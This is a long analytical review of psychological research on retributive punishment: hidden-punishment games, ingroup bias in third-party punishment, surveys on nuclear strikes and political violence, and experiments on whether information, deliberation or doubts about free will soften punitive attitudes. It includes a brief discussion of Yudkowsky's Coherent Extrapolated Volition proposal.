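Some punishers might simply have disliked seeing the trustee end up with more money. To check, Crockett and colleagues included rounds in which the computer made all the decisions, so the trustee was responsible for nothing. Someone acting out of spite or a dislike of inequality would punish the trustee in those rounds too.

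The 111 male punishers spent more on hidden punishment when the trustee had deliberately kept everything than when he had been fair or when the computer had produced the same unfair result. They also punished in secret on behalf of the bystander, though less heavily, and the evidence that they spent more on unfair trustees in this case was borderline (p = 0.052). *Does suffering suffice?* (Bauer and Poama, 2020) describes experiments on hidden punishment as evidence that many people, though not most, will pay to punish in secret.

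Afterwards, the men rated retribution as a motive at an average of only 1.75 out of 5, and deterrence at 3.06. Their retribution ratings barely correlated with how much they had spent on retributive punishment in secret (0.02), while their deterrence ratings correlated at 0.42 with how much more they had spent when the trustee would find out. However, the p-values for these correlations fit a sample of about 45 men rather than 111, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest link between what the men said about retribution and what they did.

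The stakes were also tiny. The researchers paid each man for one of his 54 rounds, picked at random, so spending all five francs in a single round cost him about nine centimes on average. The results therefore don't show how much he would give up to see a real criminal punished.

It also isn't clear that the punishers wanted the trustee to suffer. A trustee who never learns of his punishment just goes home with less money than he would have had. The men may have wanted to take away an unfair gain, which is the purpose of punishment under the fair-play theory, rather than to make him feel bad.

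Another possibility, suggested by Bauer and Poama, is that people punish in secret out of habit. In ordinary life, people often find out who has punished them, and a reputation for hitting back discourages them from trying again. Players may keep protecting their reputations even when nobody is likely to see what they do. In *What Does Revenge Want?*, McCullough (2015) argues that "revenge wants deterrence". In experiments by Krasnow and colleagues (2016), people who saw somebody mistreat another person inferred that he would also mistreat them, and punished him on that basis. When they had direct information about how he would treat them, they used that to decide whether to punish. Krasnow and colleagues conclude that the desire to punish evolved to defend the punisher's own interests.

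But a desire can persist even when satisfying it doesn't serve its original purpose. People presumably evolved a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, yet somebody who orders a diet cola wants the sweetness, not the energy. Similarly, a man may want an unfair trustee to lose money even though he knows the loss won't deter anyone. The origin of his desire may matter to whether he should keep it.

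### Testing Moore's retributivism

Bauer and Poama studied how many people share the intuition on which Michael Moore bases his retributivism, and whether they think an offender's suffering is enough for justice. They surveyed about 900 people in January 2018 through the online platform Prolific.

The study measured retributive views in three ways. When people described the most important aim of punishment in their own words, 12 percent mentioned suffering, 35 percent deterrence and 32 percent rehabilitation. When they ranked five aims, 24 percent put giving offenders what they deserve first, and another 24 percent put it last. Preventing crime came first for 34 percent and reform for 27 percent. But when asked whether criminals deserve to suffer even if it brings no benefit, 70 percent answered above the midpoint of the scale.

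Bauer and Poama trust the lower figures more and conclude that retributivism is not as widespread as Moore thinks. They worry that some people answered the third question with a punishment in mind that was already justified on other grounds. That is possible, but the other two questions have a worse problem as measures of retributivism, because they ask which aim matters *most*. A person can believe that criminals deserve to suffer and still care more about preventing crime. The third question is much closer to the definition of a retributive attitude, so most people may well be retributivists in the sense that they see some value in deserved suffering, though desert does not appear to be their main aim.

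In the experiment, all participants read about a man who raped a woman and soon afterwards suffered a head injury that made him practically certain not to reoffend. They were also told that his sentence would not influence other potential offenders. He served ten years without early release. The researchers varied how happy he was in prison, and whether he wrote apologies to his victim and asked to work for an organisation that helps abused women. Participants rated how far justice had been done, from 0 to 10.

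| Average rating of justice | No apology | Apologised and asked to help |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy in prison | 4.93 | 6.27 |
| Neither happy nor unhappy | 5.43 | 6.49 |
| Very unhappy in prison | 5.61 | 6.72 |

Making the prisoner very unhappy rather than very happy raised the rating by about 0.6 points, while the apology and offer of help raised it by about 1.2. People saw more justice when the prisoner was happy and apologised than when he was unhappy and didn't. Bauer and Poama infer that suffering is not enough for justice, but they call the evidence mixed because suffering had some effect.

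Moore could answer that remorse makes a just punishment better but isn't necessary for one. Bauer and Poama reply that anyone who settles for substantially less justice than is available accepts an injustice. This seems too demanding. A borrower who repays a loan and thanks the lender has behaved better than one who only repays it, but both have paid what they owed.

The experiment also had no version in which the prisoner went free, as he effectively does in the island case. Even the happiest prisoner lost ten years of freedom, and for many retributivists that loss is the deserved punishment, whatever his mood. The experiment therefore measured how much unhappiness adds to a long prison sentence, and doesn't show whether people would insist on the sentence when it prevents nothing.

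### Wanting the offender to understand

The importance of the apology fits other evidence that people punish partly to communicate a message. In laboratory experiments that Bauer and Poama describe, people who had punished a wrongdoer felt significantly more satisfied that justice had been done only when he showed remorse, not when he merely suffered. In Crockett's game, too, men punished more often and more heavily when the trustee would find out about it.

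Crockett and colleagues point out that these men may just have wanted to hurt the trustee's feelings as well as reduce his earnings. The experiments on remorse make this less plausible as a general explanation, because somebody who only wanted to cause distress should have been satisfied with a wrongdoer who suffered and learned nothing. The findings fit Antony Duff's version of retributivism better than Moore's, because in Duff's version punishment is meant to bring the offender to repent.

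Still, remorse is rarely a full substitute for punishment. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a 2006 study by Gromet and Darley, who asked people to send offenders to one of three courts: one that only repaired the harm, one that only punished, and one that did both. People were willing to use the purely restorative court for minor offences such as Halloween mischief, but not for attempted rape or murder.

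Someone who punishes to make the offender understand has a reason to stop once the offender does. They therefore have little reason to want eternal punishment unless they think some people will never repent. However, none of these experiments asked participants about unlimited punishment.

### Punishing people who cooperate

Some people also pay to punish those who have done nothing wrong. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a game with groups in 16 cities around the world. Players chose how much of their money to put into a common fund that benefited everyone in their group, and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In some cities they punished almost only players who had contributed little, while in others they punished generous players about as much as selfish ones. In some places, punishing generous players cancelled out the increase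 in cooperation that punishment can bring. It was more common in countries where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak.

Desert can't explain this, since nobody deserves to lose money for helping the group. Nor can a wish to help the group, since discouraging contributions leaves it poorer. Some players may have been taking revenge on generous players who they thought had punished them in an earlier round. Others may have resented people who made them look selfish, or wanted to finish ahead.

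Crockett and colleagues saw a few cases of the same behaviour in Zurich, where some men paid to punish trustees who had returned half the money. These men spent about as much when the trustee would never find out as when he would, which suggests that they wanted to harm him rather than send a message. But with so few cases, the researchers could easily have missed a difference, and they propose repeating the test in populations where such punishment is more common.

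Willingness to pay for punishment is therefore not enough to identify a retributive attitude. Crockett's evidence for retribution comes from comparing how people punished unfair trustees, fair trustees and trustees whose decisions were made by a computer. Without that comparison, researchers could not distinguish people who punish only unfairness from people who punish anyone they can, because both would punish an unfair trustee.

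## Studies of harsher punishment for outgroups

Two people who commit the same wrong with the same intentions deserve the same punishment, so people who punish only because of desert should punish a cheat equally whether he supports their own football club or its rival. Experimenters can therefore keep the wrong constant, change only the wrongdoer's group, and measure how much harsher the punishment gets. Desert can't explain the difference, though deterrence might explain part of it if outsiders are more likely to attack the group again. Loyalty and hostility are more obvious explanations.

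### Punishing rivals, strangers and allies

Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006) worked with two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika. One player received ten kina (the local currency) and decided how much to give to a second player, who had nothing. An observer with five kina could then spend one or two of them to punish the first player, who lost three kina for each one spent. The observer knew which groups the players came from but not who they were.

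Observers protected victims in their own group much more than victims in the other group, whichever group the selfish player belonged to. Their bias therefore depended mainly on the victim's group rather than the selfish player's. Selfish players expected an observer from their own group to be lenient, and were selfish more often when they had one.

That experiment had no neutral players, so it couldn't separate favouritism towards insiders from hostility towards outsiders. Schiller, Baumgartner and Knoch (2014) added neutral players in *Intergroup bias in third-party punishment stems from both ingroup favoritism and outgroup discrimination*. They recruited 39 football fans and 50 supporters of political parties in Switzerland. Participants judged an earlier game in which two players each had 20 points and could either keep them or pass them to the other player, which doubled them. In the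 most important rounds, someone from the participant's own side had passed his points and the other player had kept his, so the selfish player had 60 points and the other had none. For each round the participant received ten points, worth about a dollar, and each point spent on punishment took three from the selfish player.

Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection*, ran a similar comparison with 600 Americans who took a side on abortion. In this study, the participants were the victims. They could take 30 cents from a player who had divided a dollar or, in another version of the game, refuse to play with that player again, and neither response cost them anything.

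| Average response | Insider | Neutral | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points spent punishing a selfish player (Schiller) | 1.99 | 2.61 | 3.85 |
| Points spent punishing a cooperative player (Schiller) | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Took 30 cents from the other player (Loustau) | 29% | 33% | 42% |
| Refused to play with him again (Loustau) | 44% | 45% | 47% |

The Swiss participants spent almost twice as much on punishing a selfish rival as on punishing a selfish ally. About two thirds of that gap comes from punishing rivals more harshly than neutral players, and one third from punishing allies more leniently. In the American study, the extra harshness towards outsiders was clear, but the leniency towards insiders was small enough to be due to chance.

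Participants spent 0.74 points more on rivals who had cooperated than on strangers who had cooperated (second row of the table), even though these rivals had done nothing wrong. They spent 1.24 points more on selfish rivals than on selfish strangers. So more than half of the extra punishment of selfish rivals may have reflected a wish to make a rival poorer rather than a response to selfishness. Selfishness did seem to widen the gap, but the evidence for that is borderline (p = 0.052).

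Schiller and colleagues also asked people about their motives. Those who were especially harsh on rivals tended to report a stronger wish for retribution against them (a correlation of 0.33) and to expect more satisfaction from punishing them (0.28). This harshness was not correlated with a wish to improve the rival's behaviour (0.01). Leniency towards allies was also correlated with differences in the retribution motive, but not with expected satisfaction. People apparently looked forward to punishing rivals more than they looked forward to punishing strangers.

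These participants had strong loyalties, and the researchers chose the opposing groups because they were rivals. When people's ties to their group are weaker, the bias almost disappears. In an earlier study, Loustau and colleagues assigned 659 people to Team Cat or Team Owl according to the first word they noticed in a puzzle. Participants could give the other player up to 30 cents or take up to 30 cents from them, and on average they treated outsiders only about two cents worse than insiders.

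A partner's group made no clear difference to whether participants refused to play with them again. Loustau and colleagues suggest that people avoid partners to protect themselves but punish partly to defend their group. That may be right, but participants who rejected a partner got another from that partner's group. Someone who distrusted everyone on the other side of the abortion debate therefore gained nothing by rejecting one of them, so the test could have missed a real bias.

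Hostility also seems less important when no punishment is involved. Doğan, Glowacki and Rusch, in *Ingroup Love Drives Ingroup Bias Within Natural Groups*, studied groups in Ethiopia, some of them enemies. People showed more concern for their own group, especially if its identity was strong, but enmity with the other group had no effect. Perhaps people who are indifferent to outsiders when sharing money become hostile when an outsider's wrongdoing gives them a reason. *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, a 2014 meta-analysis, found a small to medium preference for cooperating with insiders. But cooperation and punishment could easily follow different patterns, so we can't use its average to estimate the bias in punishment.

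### When insiders get the harsher punishment

Some experiments find that people punish members of their own group more harshly than outsiders, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. A member who behaves badly embarrasses the whole group or harms cooperation within it, so other members may have more reason to punish him than to punish an outsider.

Shinada, Yamagishi and Ohmura, in *False friends are worse than bitter enemies* (2004), tested this with 87 students at Hokkaido University. Each student first played a gift-giving game with fictitious members of their own faculty. They then saw how much six players, also fictitious, had given, and could pay to punish any of them. Three of the six were from the student's faculty and three from another. The least generous had given only 50 of 200 yen.

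On average, students who had given everything directed 50 percent of their punishment spending at this cheat if he was an insider and 25 percent if he was an outsider. Less generous students directed more at an outsider (45 percent) than at an insider (22 percent). Among all students, anger and a sense of unfairness were linked to punishing the insider but not the outsider.

Shinada and colleagues suspect that people punish insiders out of moral outrage and outsiders to get ahead of them. In an unpublished follow-up, they made each yen spent on punishment cost the target one yen instead of three, so that punishing no longer improved the punisher's position relative to the target. Punishment of outsiders fell sharply, while punishment of insiders hardly changed. If this finding holds up, much of what looks like retribution against outsiders is competition. But the original result depends on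 splitting 87 people into four groups, and the researchers hadn't predicted what the less generous students would do.

Certainty about guilt may also matter. Schiller and colleagues describe research by van Prooijen (2006), in which people judged outsiders more harshly than insiders when guilt was uncertain, but insiders more harshly when it was certain. On this account, people give their own side the benefit of the doubt but feel betrayed when guilt is certain. In the Swiss game, a player might have kept his points only because he feared the other would do the same, which left plenty of room to give allies the benefit of the doubt.

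The black sheep effect is less well established than textbooks suggest. Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023), in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, point out that several of the classic experiments had between 28 and 66 participants. They report six new experiments with 1,132 people in France and the United States. In three, Americans read about a fight between American and foreign basketball fans, then said how much they blamed the fans who started it and how large a fine those fans should pay. Other participants judged a homophobic or dogmatic person who was either similar to them or different in age or nationality.

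The average difference between insiders and outsiders was −0.01 standard deviations, and the data rule out anything much larger than 0.07 in either direction. So people were about equally harsh towards both. Most of the group divisions were weak, though (French students may not see a 50-year-old as an enemy), and dogmatism is not a crime. The basketball fights are a better test, and they showed no bias.

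Other results are just as mixed. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* notes that in most standard games with an outside observer, the observer punishes most harshly when an outsider wrongs an insider, whereas participants in some bargaining games punish insiders more harshly. In *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game*, participants punished insiders and outsiders about equally. People therefore punish outsiders more harshly in some settings, particularly when rivals harm their own side, but not in all.

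### Punishing people for what others did

In all of these games, the person who lost money had at least made a decision. *Vicarious Retribution* (Lickel et al., 2006) examined cases in which neither the avenger nor the target took part in the original conflict. For example, a man hears that somebody from another town has beaten up his neighbour, and he attacks the next person he meets from that town. Lickel and colleagues argue that this is more likely when the avenger identifies strongly with his own group and sees the other group as a tightly connected unit. He can then blame all its members for encouraging the attack or failing to prevent it.

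Gaertner, Iuzzini and O'Mara (2008) tested the part of this theory that concerns the target group. Participants encountered three people who appeared either as separate individuals or as a close-knit group, and in some cases one of the three rejected them. Participants could then act aggressively towards all three. They were most aggressive when they had been rejected and the three looked like a group, even though only one of them had done the rejecting. Because the participants had suffered the rejection themselves, this is evidence of collective blame rather than of revenge on someone else's behalf.

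Vicarious retribution fails the test that separated the retributivist from the sadist in the case of the murderer on the island, because the avenger punishes an innocent person. He may still believe that he is doing justice, but he is mistaken about who is responsible. He could in principle correct that mistake without giving up his belief in desert.

He might also have a practical motive. Schiller and colleagues suggest that punishing attackers from a rival group may give one's own group a reputation that deters further attacks. Hurting an innocent member of the rival group could have the same effect, if the group's members care about one another. This is an old objection to purely preventive theories of punishment, which can justify punishing the innocent when doing so deters others.

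### Pleasure at rivals' misfortune

The satisfaction the Swiss participants expected from punishing rivals fits research on *schadenfreude*, or pleasure at other people's misfortune. Cikara, Botvinick and Fiske (2011) scanned the brains of Red Sox and Yankees fans while they watched baseball plays. When the rival team failed, even when it was playing a third team, the fans reported pleasure, and a part of the brain that responds to rewards became more active. Fans with a stronger response in this area said they were more likely to heckle, threaten or hit a rival fan.

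The sample was small, and people who say they might hit a Yankees fan would not necessarily do it. But the result suggests that people can enjoy an outgroup's misfortune without having a sadistic character. A sadism questionnaire that measures enjoyment of suffering in general could miss someone who is kind to everyone except supporters of one team or members of one ethnic group.

A common explanation of cruelty towards outgroups is dehumanisation, which means seeing people as less than fully human. Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) measured it directly by asking people to place various groups on a scale illustrated with a picture of an ape evolving into a man. People who placed Arabs or Muslims lower on the scale were more likely to support torture and harsh retaliation against them.

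However, wanting someone to suffer for their wrongs requires seeing them as capable of suffering and of moral choice. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017), found that descriptions that dehumanised strangers made people more willing to harm them for money, but not more willing to harm them for behaving immorally. Denying people's capacity to think and feel also correlated with support for drone strikes that kill civilians as a side effect, but not with support for the death penalty.

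Both findings can be true if they concern different things. Someone who rates an enemy low on the ape-to-human scale may be expressing contempt while still believing that the enemy feels pain and is to blame for what he did. If so, persuading people that their enemies are fully human would help protect bystanders, but it might not make anyone less keen to punish the guilty.

### A nuclear strike on Iranian civilians

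In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about killing outsiders on a far larger scale. In July 2015, 780 people read about an imaginary war that began when Iran attacked an American ship and killed 2,403 military personnel, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. The war had reached a stalemate. The United States could continue its ground invasion, in which 20,000 American soldiers were expected to die, or try to force a surrender by bombing Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city.

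| What the alternative to the invasion involved | Preferred to bomb the city |
|---|---|
| Nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| Nuclear strike killing 2 million civilians | 48% |
| Conventional bombing killing 100,000 civilians | 67% |

Multiplying the civilian deaths by twenty reduced support for the strike by only eight percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance in groups of this size. About 60 percent said they would approve of either nuclear strike if the president ordered it. In another version, the United States could instead end the war through a diplomatic settlement short of unconditional surrender, and 40 percent still preferred the nuclear strike.

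Most of this support need not be punitive. The strike was supposed to save 20,000 American lives, so someone who values each of those lives at more than five Iranian ones could choose it at 100,000 Iranian deaths without wanting any Iranian to suffer. That is favouritism on an appalling scale. The diplomatic version is more troubling because a settlement could end the fighting without a nuclear strike, though some people may have thought the settlement wouldn't last.

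More direct evidence of a punitive motive is that supporters of the death penalty for murderers were more likely to favour the nuclear strike, even though Mashhad's civilians had not murdered anyone. In *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row* (2020), Slovic and colleagues found the same link in a survey of Democrats and Republicans, and also found that people who supported harmful policies, including the strike, tended to think the victims were to blame. As in vicarious retribution, people seem to extend guilt from a government to everyone who lives under it. However, these are correlations, and people who chose the strike may have blamed its victims afterwards to justify it.

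Carpenter and Montgomery, in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), challenged the bleakest reading of the original experiment. They repeated its question about conventional bombing and added others about morality and law. Most respondents said that it is wrong to target civilians, though many would accept it in some circumstances. The original experiment offered a costly invasion as the main alternative and included nothing about law or ethics. Its 56 percent is best read as the share of Americans who can be led to choose the strike by a scenario designed to resemble 1945, rather than the share who want Iranian civilians dead.

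### Loyalty and support for revenge

If hostility to outgroups makes people more punitive, those who care most about group loyalty might also be the most supportive of revenge. Wang, Law and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Investigating Relationships Between Moral Foundations and Support for Revenge*. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into two that protect individuals (avoiding harm and being fair) and three that bind groups together (loyalty, authority and purity).

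In the first study, 299 Americans answered questions about their moral values, their own tendency to take revenge, and revenge as a purpose of punishment. Wang and colleagues measured the last of these with Gerber and Jackson's revenge scale.

People who cared more about the three binding values were more likely to accept revenge as a purpose of punishment (a correlation of 0.37), but no more likely to take revenge themselves (−0.04). Loyalty on its own correlated with accepting revenge (0.30), but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the other values, while the link with respect for authority remained. So people who want punishment to serve as revenge seem to care more about order than about their own group. Fairness also predicted acceptance of revenge in that analysis, perhaps because some people think fairness means treating offenders as they treated others.

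The second study, with 852 people, described a victim of rape or molestation whose friends took revenge, either by attacking the perpetrator or by exposing him online. On average, participants rated how justified this was at 5.2 and 5.7 out of 7. People who cared about harm and fairness were more likely to call this revenge justified (correlations of 0.18 and 0.17), though they had not been more likely to justify revenge in general. Those with strong binding values were more likely to blame the victim.

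Wang and colleagues conclude that people with strong binding values were less supportive of revenge in this case. But the correlations between those values and justifying the revenge were close to zero (0.05 and −0.05), so the data show only that these people blamed the victim more. Neither study varied the perpetrator's group, so neither can show whether loyal people take harsher revenge on outsiders. Still, a general value such as preventing harm can evidently count against revenge in the abstract but in favour of it when there is a particular victim.

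### How many people support political violence?

Political parties are outgroups to each other, and some surveys suggest that many Americans would support violence against the other side. In a 2022 survey by Wintemute and colleagues, about a third of adults said that violence was usually or always justified to advance at least one of 17 political objectives. But counting anyone who said yes even once means that accidental answers could inflate the total. If 2 percent of answers to each question were accidental, and the accidents were independent, then 1 − 0.98¹⁷, or 29 percent, of people who support no violence would appear to support some. Real accidents cluster among careless people, so the true error would be smaller, but it could still be large.

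*Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), by Sean Westwood and colleagues, argues that earlier estimates of this support, which ranged from 8 to 40 percent, were too high. Westwood and colleagues suspected that many respondents weren't paying attention and that the rest interpreted "violence" differently, as anything from shoving to murder. In four experiments with 4,904 people, they described specific acts, such as a driver hitting members of the other party with his car, and checked whether respondents had taken in the story.

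The median estimate of support for violence fell from 18.5 percent in earlier work to 2.9 percent. Even on generous assumptions about what inattentive people really thought, the figure was at most about 7 percent. Nearly everyone wanted the attackers charged with a crime. Inattention had also made the links between support for violence and other attitudes look about four times stronger than they were.

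Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, who had produced some of the higher estimates, replied that support for violence is conditional and that researchers need several measures to capture it. They have a point, since a Democrat may be horrified by a driver who runs over Republicans at random and still think violence would be justified if Republicans attacked first. Westwood's figures better indicate how many people approve of an unprovoked political crime, but they could miss people who would approve of retaliation. However, most legal systems allow violence in self-defence, so it would be misleading to count someone as an extremist for approving of it.

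The same ambiguity affects newer polls. In an NPR/PBS News/Marist poll in autumn 2025, soon after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, 30 percent of Americans agreed that people may have to resort to violence to get the country back on track, compared with about a fifth in spring 2024. Some of them were probably predicting violence rather than wishing for it. The increase is harder to dismiss than the 30 percent figure itself, because vague wording and careless answers should have affected both polls similarly.

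International figures depend just as much on definitions. *Radicalization in Context* (Joshi, Hruschka and Sabic-El-Rayess) analysed answers from 59,758 adults in 53 countries to a World Values Survey question about whether terrorism for political, ideological or religious ends is justifiable. The question used the same ten-point scale as the death penalty question, and the paper counted any answer above 1 (never justifiable) as support. A respondent who chose 2 may have been thinking of an exceptional case, such as a plot to kill Hitler, and random answers would count as support nine times out of ten.

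Differences between countries account for about a fifth of the variation in this measure, somewhat more than for the death penalty. Joshi and colleagues found more support among people who struggled to meet basic needs or approved of military or religious rule, and less among those who felt they belonged and had control over their lives. Religious people were less likely to justify terrorism, but people who put faith above science were more likely to. Each person was interviewed only once, so, as with the death penalty, the data can't show whether hardship makes people more willing to justify violence.

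## Whether information and reflection change punitive attitudes

Polls and experiments measure what people want now, often after a few seconds' thought. Some proposals would have a powerful AI serve people's idealised preferences, meaning what they would want with more knowledge and reflection. If the desire for others to suffer faded under those conditions, the survey figures on hell and revenge would matter much less. Nobody can test this directly, but researchers have given people facts, arguments or a weekend of discussion and then asked them again.

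### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk. It suggests that a superintelligent AI should begin by predicting what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". The AI would then act on the wishes that most strongly agreed. Yudkowsky saw this as a starting point that could be replaced if those same wishes favored something better.

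His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't really help him.

Yudkowsky then applies the same reasoning to Fred's character. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and has made up the justification. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. It predicts that if Fred hated less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of what Fred wants in the sense that matters.

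This hope that cruelty would drop out depends heavily on what Fred is already like. If he had no wish to stop hating, the AI would have no reason to imagine him with less hatred. A man who correctly believes that Steve is a murderer, and is glad to hate him for it, might still want Steve dead after any amount of extrapolation.

Yudkowsky knew that the hope could fail. He guessed that most people want to be better, but called his evidence for this worthless, and he asked what would happen if only 20 percent of humanity turned out to be nice. The other 80 percent wouldn't vote to send themselves to hell, but they might allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them. He declined to add a rule against this because he thought that programmers who fix the outcome in advance have in effect taken over the world. He would consider at most a "Last Judge", a person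 who sees the predicted outcome and can only approve or stop it.

### Testing Justice Marshall's prediction

Three decades earlier, US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall made a similar appeal to idealised preferences in *Furman v. Georgia*, the case that struck down the death penalty as states then applied it. In his concurring opinion, Marshall (1972) argued that ordinary polls are of little use in deciding whether the public finds a punishment unacceptable, because the question is what people would think if they were fully informed. He listed facts that he expected to change their minds: the death penalty deters no better than life imprisonment, costs more, falls mostly on the poor and on minorities, and has killed innocent people.

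Marshall realised that someone could accept all this and still think that murderers deserve to die. But he couldn't believe that Americans would knowingly support "purposeless vengeance". The researchers who tested his ideas were less optimistic. According to Cochran's *Marshall Hypotheses*, they derived three predictions from his opinion: people who know more about the death penalty support it less, information turns people against it, and information has no effect on those who support the death penalty for retribution. Cochran counts almost 30 published tests.

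Sarat and Vidmar (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, ran the earliest well-known test of whether information changes support for the death penalty. *Executing the Innocent* (Clarke, Lambert and Whitt, 2001) describes the study in a review. Of 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, some read an essay on the weakness of the deterrence argument, some read about problems such as racial discrimination and botched executions, some read both, and a control group read about something else. Support for the death penalty fell substantially, but the information didn't produce a majority against it.

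Marshall cited this study as confirmation of his view in his dissent in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), the decision that let executions resume. The study supported his claim that an informed public would think differently about the death penalty, but not his prediction that informed people would reject it. He also conceded that 35 states had passed new death penalty laws since 1972.

An hour with a single essay leaves people far from fully informed. Later researchers gave people more information and more time. Clarke and colleagues describe tests by Vidmar and Dittenhoffer (1981); Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991, *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*); and Wright, Bohm and Jamieson (1995).

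| Test | Participants | Information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarat and Vidmar | 181 residents of Amherst | One short essay | Support fell, but no majority against |
| Vidmar and Dittenhoffer | 39 Canadian students | A 3,500-word essay, library readings and group discussion | Opposition rose from 33 to 71 percent |
| Bohm, Clark and Aveni | 272 students in Alabama, 190 of them in the course | A course of about 40 hours | Modest fall, and most still in favour |
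| Wright, Bohm and Jamieson | 106 students, 38 of them in the course | A course on the death penalty | Slight fall, and most still in favour |

Only the Canadian test, the smallest, produced the majority opposition that Marshall predicted. Its percentages are consistent with an experimental group of 21 students, in which opposition rose from 7 to 15. The Alabama course is closer to what Marshall had in mind, but its students chose to take it and may have been more open to persuasion than most people.

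Bohm and his co-authors also found that information had little effect on support for the death penalty to the extent that this support rested on retribution. A survey of 500 Californians by Ellsworth and Ross (1983) suggests that much other support is just as hard to change. Most respondents said they would keep their view of the death penalty even if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. This fits the finding by Carlsmith and colleagues that people cite deterrence as a reason for punishment but don't let it affect the sentences they choose.

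Information can also make people *more* punitive. *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* reports an experiment in which 187 undergraduates received information either for or against the death penalty. Those who had opposed the death penalty became less opposed, while those who had favoured it didn't significantly change. So knowing more doesn't reliably make people more merciful, and an AI that extrapolates their wishes would need to give them the facts on both sides.

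Even balanced evidence may not reduce disagreement. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it read about one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it doesn't. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better, and both sides reported that their views had become more extreme. But the students were judging changes in their own views, which people may not do accurately.

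### Changes that wear off

Bohm went on to follow some of his students for more than ten years. Bohm and Vogel (2004), in *More than ten years after*, report that general support for the death penalty fell significantly after the course but had returned to its original level at the first follow-up, two or three years later. After ten years it was slightly higher still.

This rebound has at least two plausible explanations, with different implications for idealised preferences. The students may have forgotten the facts, in which case idealised versions of them with perfect memory would have kept the milder view. Or they may have been going along with their teacher and classmates, and never really held the milder view. A study by Sandys (1995) found no rebound about a year after a course in which students led much of the discussion themselves, but it had only 23 students and a shorter follow-up,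 so it doesn't settle the matter.

Clarke and colleagues think that earlier researchers gave up too soon on persuading retributivists with facts. They argue that retributivists care about facts too, because they want to punish the guilty and have to know who is guilty. If the death penalty inevitably kills innocent people, retributivists have a strong reason to oppose it on their own principles. In their pilot study, most participants became at least slightly less supportive of the death penalty after reading about wrongful convictions, though few changed their views dramatically.

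The argument is good, but the pilot study doesn't really test it. Clarke and colleagues say only that many of their participants were likely retributivists. Even if all of them were, a retributivist who turns against executions because courts make mistakes can still believe that the guilty deserve to die. His retributive attitude hasn't changed, and an AI that could identify the guilty with near certainty would remove his objection to executions.

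### A weekend in Manchester

A deliberative poll comes closer to deliberation than having students read essays chosen by a researcher. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring part of it together for a few days to discuss the subject in small groups and question experts and politicians, and then repeat the survey. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the first one, which brought about 300 people to Manchester in 1994 to discuss crime.

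The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57 percent before the weekend to 38 percent afterwards. The share who wanted courts to send fewer people to prison rose from 29 to 44 percent. These are large shifts for a few days of discussion, but support for the death penalty and for making prison life tougher hardly changed.

The belief that changed most was about whether prison works, and experts and statistics can correct beliefs of that kind. The views that didn't change may depend more on what people think criminals deserve. This pattern is only suggestive, though, because some people want tough prisons as a deterrent.

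The jurors in the Tasmanian study by Kate Warner, Julia Davis and colleagues had a different kind of information, from days or weeks of close contact with one case. Most accepted the judge's sentence in that case, but their opinions of courts in general softened much less, especially on sex crimes. Learning about one offender apparently does little to change a person's general principles. An AI that extrapolated people's views by making them vividly aware of each offender's life might therefore get milder results than one that gave them better statistics.

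### Weakening belief in free will

If people could not have acted differently, perhaps they do not deserve to suffer. Doubts about free will are therefore one way reflection could weaken the retributive attitude itself, rather than just support for a particular punishment.

In *Free Will and Punishment* (2014), Shariff and colleagues had students read either a passage that rejects free will or an unrelated one, then recommend a prison sentence for a man who had beaten someone to death. The case described treatment that would almost certainly stop him from reoffending, which left retribution as a main reason for prison. Students who read the passage against free will recommended about five years, and the others about ten.

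Later results are much weaker. Genschow and colleagues (2021) gave similar texts to 87 professional judges, which weakened their belief in free will but didn't change their sentencing. In a meta-analysis of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022) found that such texts and exercises lower belief in free will by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. After accounting for small samples and for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found little evidence that the texts and exercises also change attitudes or behaviour.

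A real loss of belief in free will might still affect support for punishment. A magazine article changes the belief only slightly, so any effect on punishment would be smaller still. If a fall of one standard deviation in belief lowered support for punishment by 0.2 standard deviations, a text that lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations would lower support by about 0.06 standard deviations (0.29 × 0.2). An experiment would need more than 4,000 people in each group to detect this reliably, and most have had a few hundred people or fewer.

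Martin, Rigoni and Vohs (2017), in *Free will beliefs predict attitudes toward unethical behavior and criminal punishment*, analysed survey answers from 65,111 people in 46 countries. People with a stronger belief in free will were more supportive of severe punishment, in both honest and corrupt countries, though a survey can't establish that the belief causes the support. The link is also weak. Each extra point of belief in free will went with only about 0.07 points more support on a ten-point scale, so the firmest believers and the firmest sceptics would differ by roughly a point.

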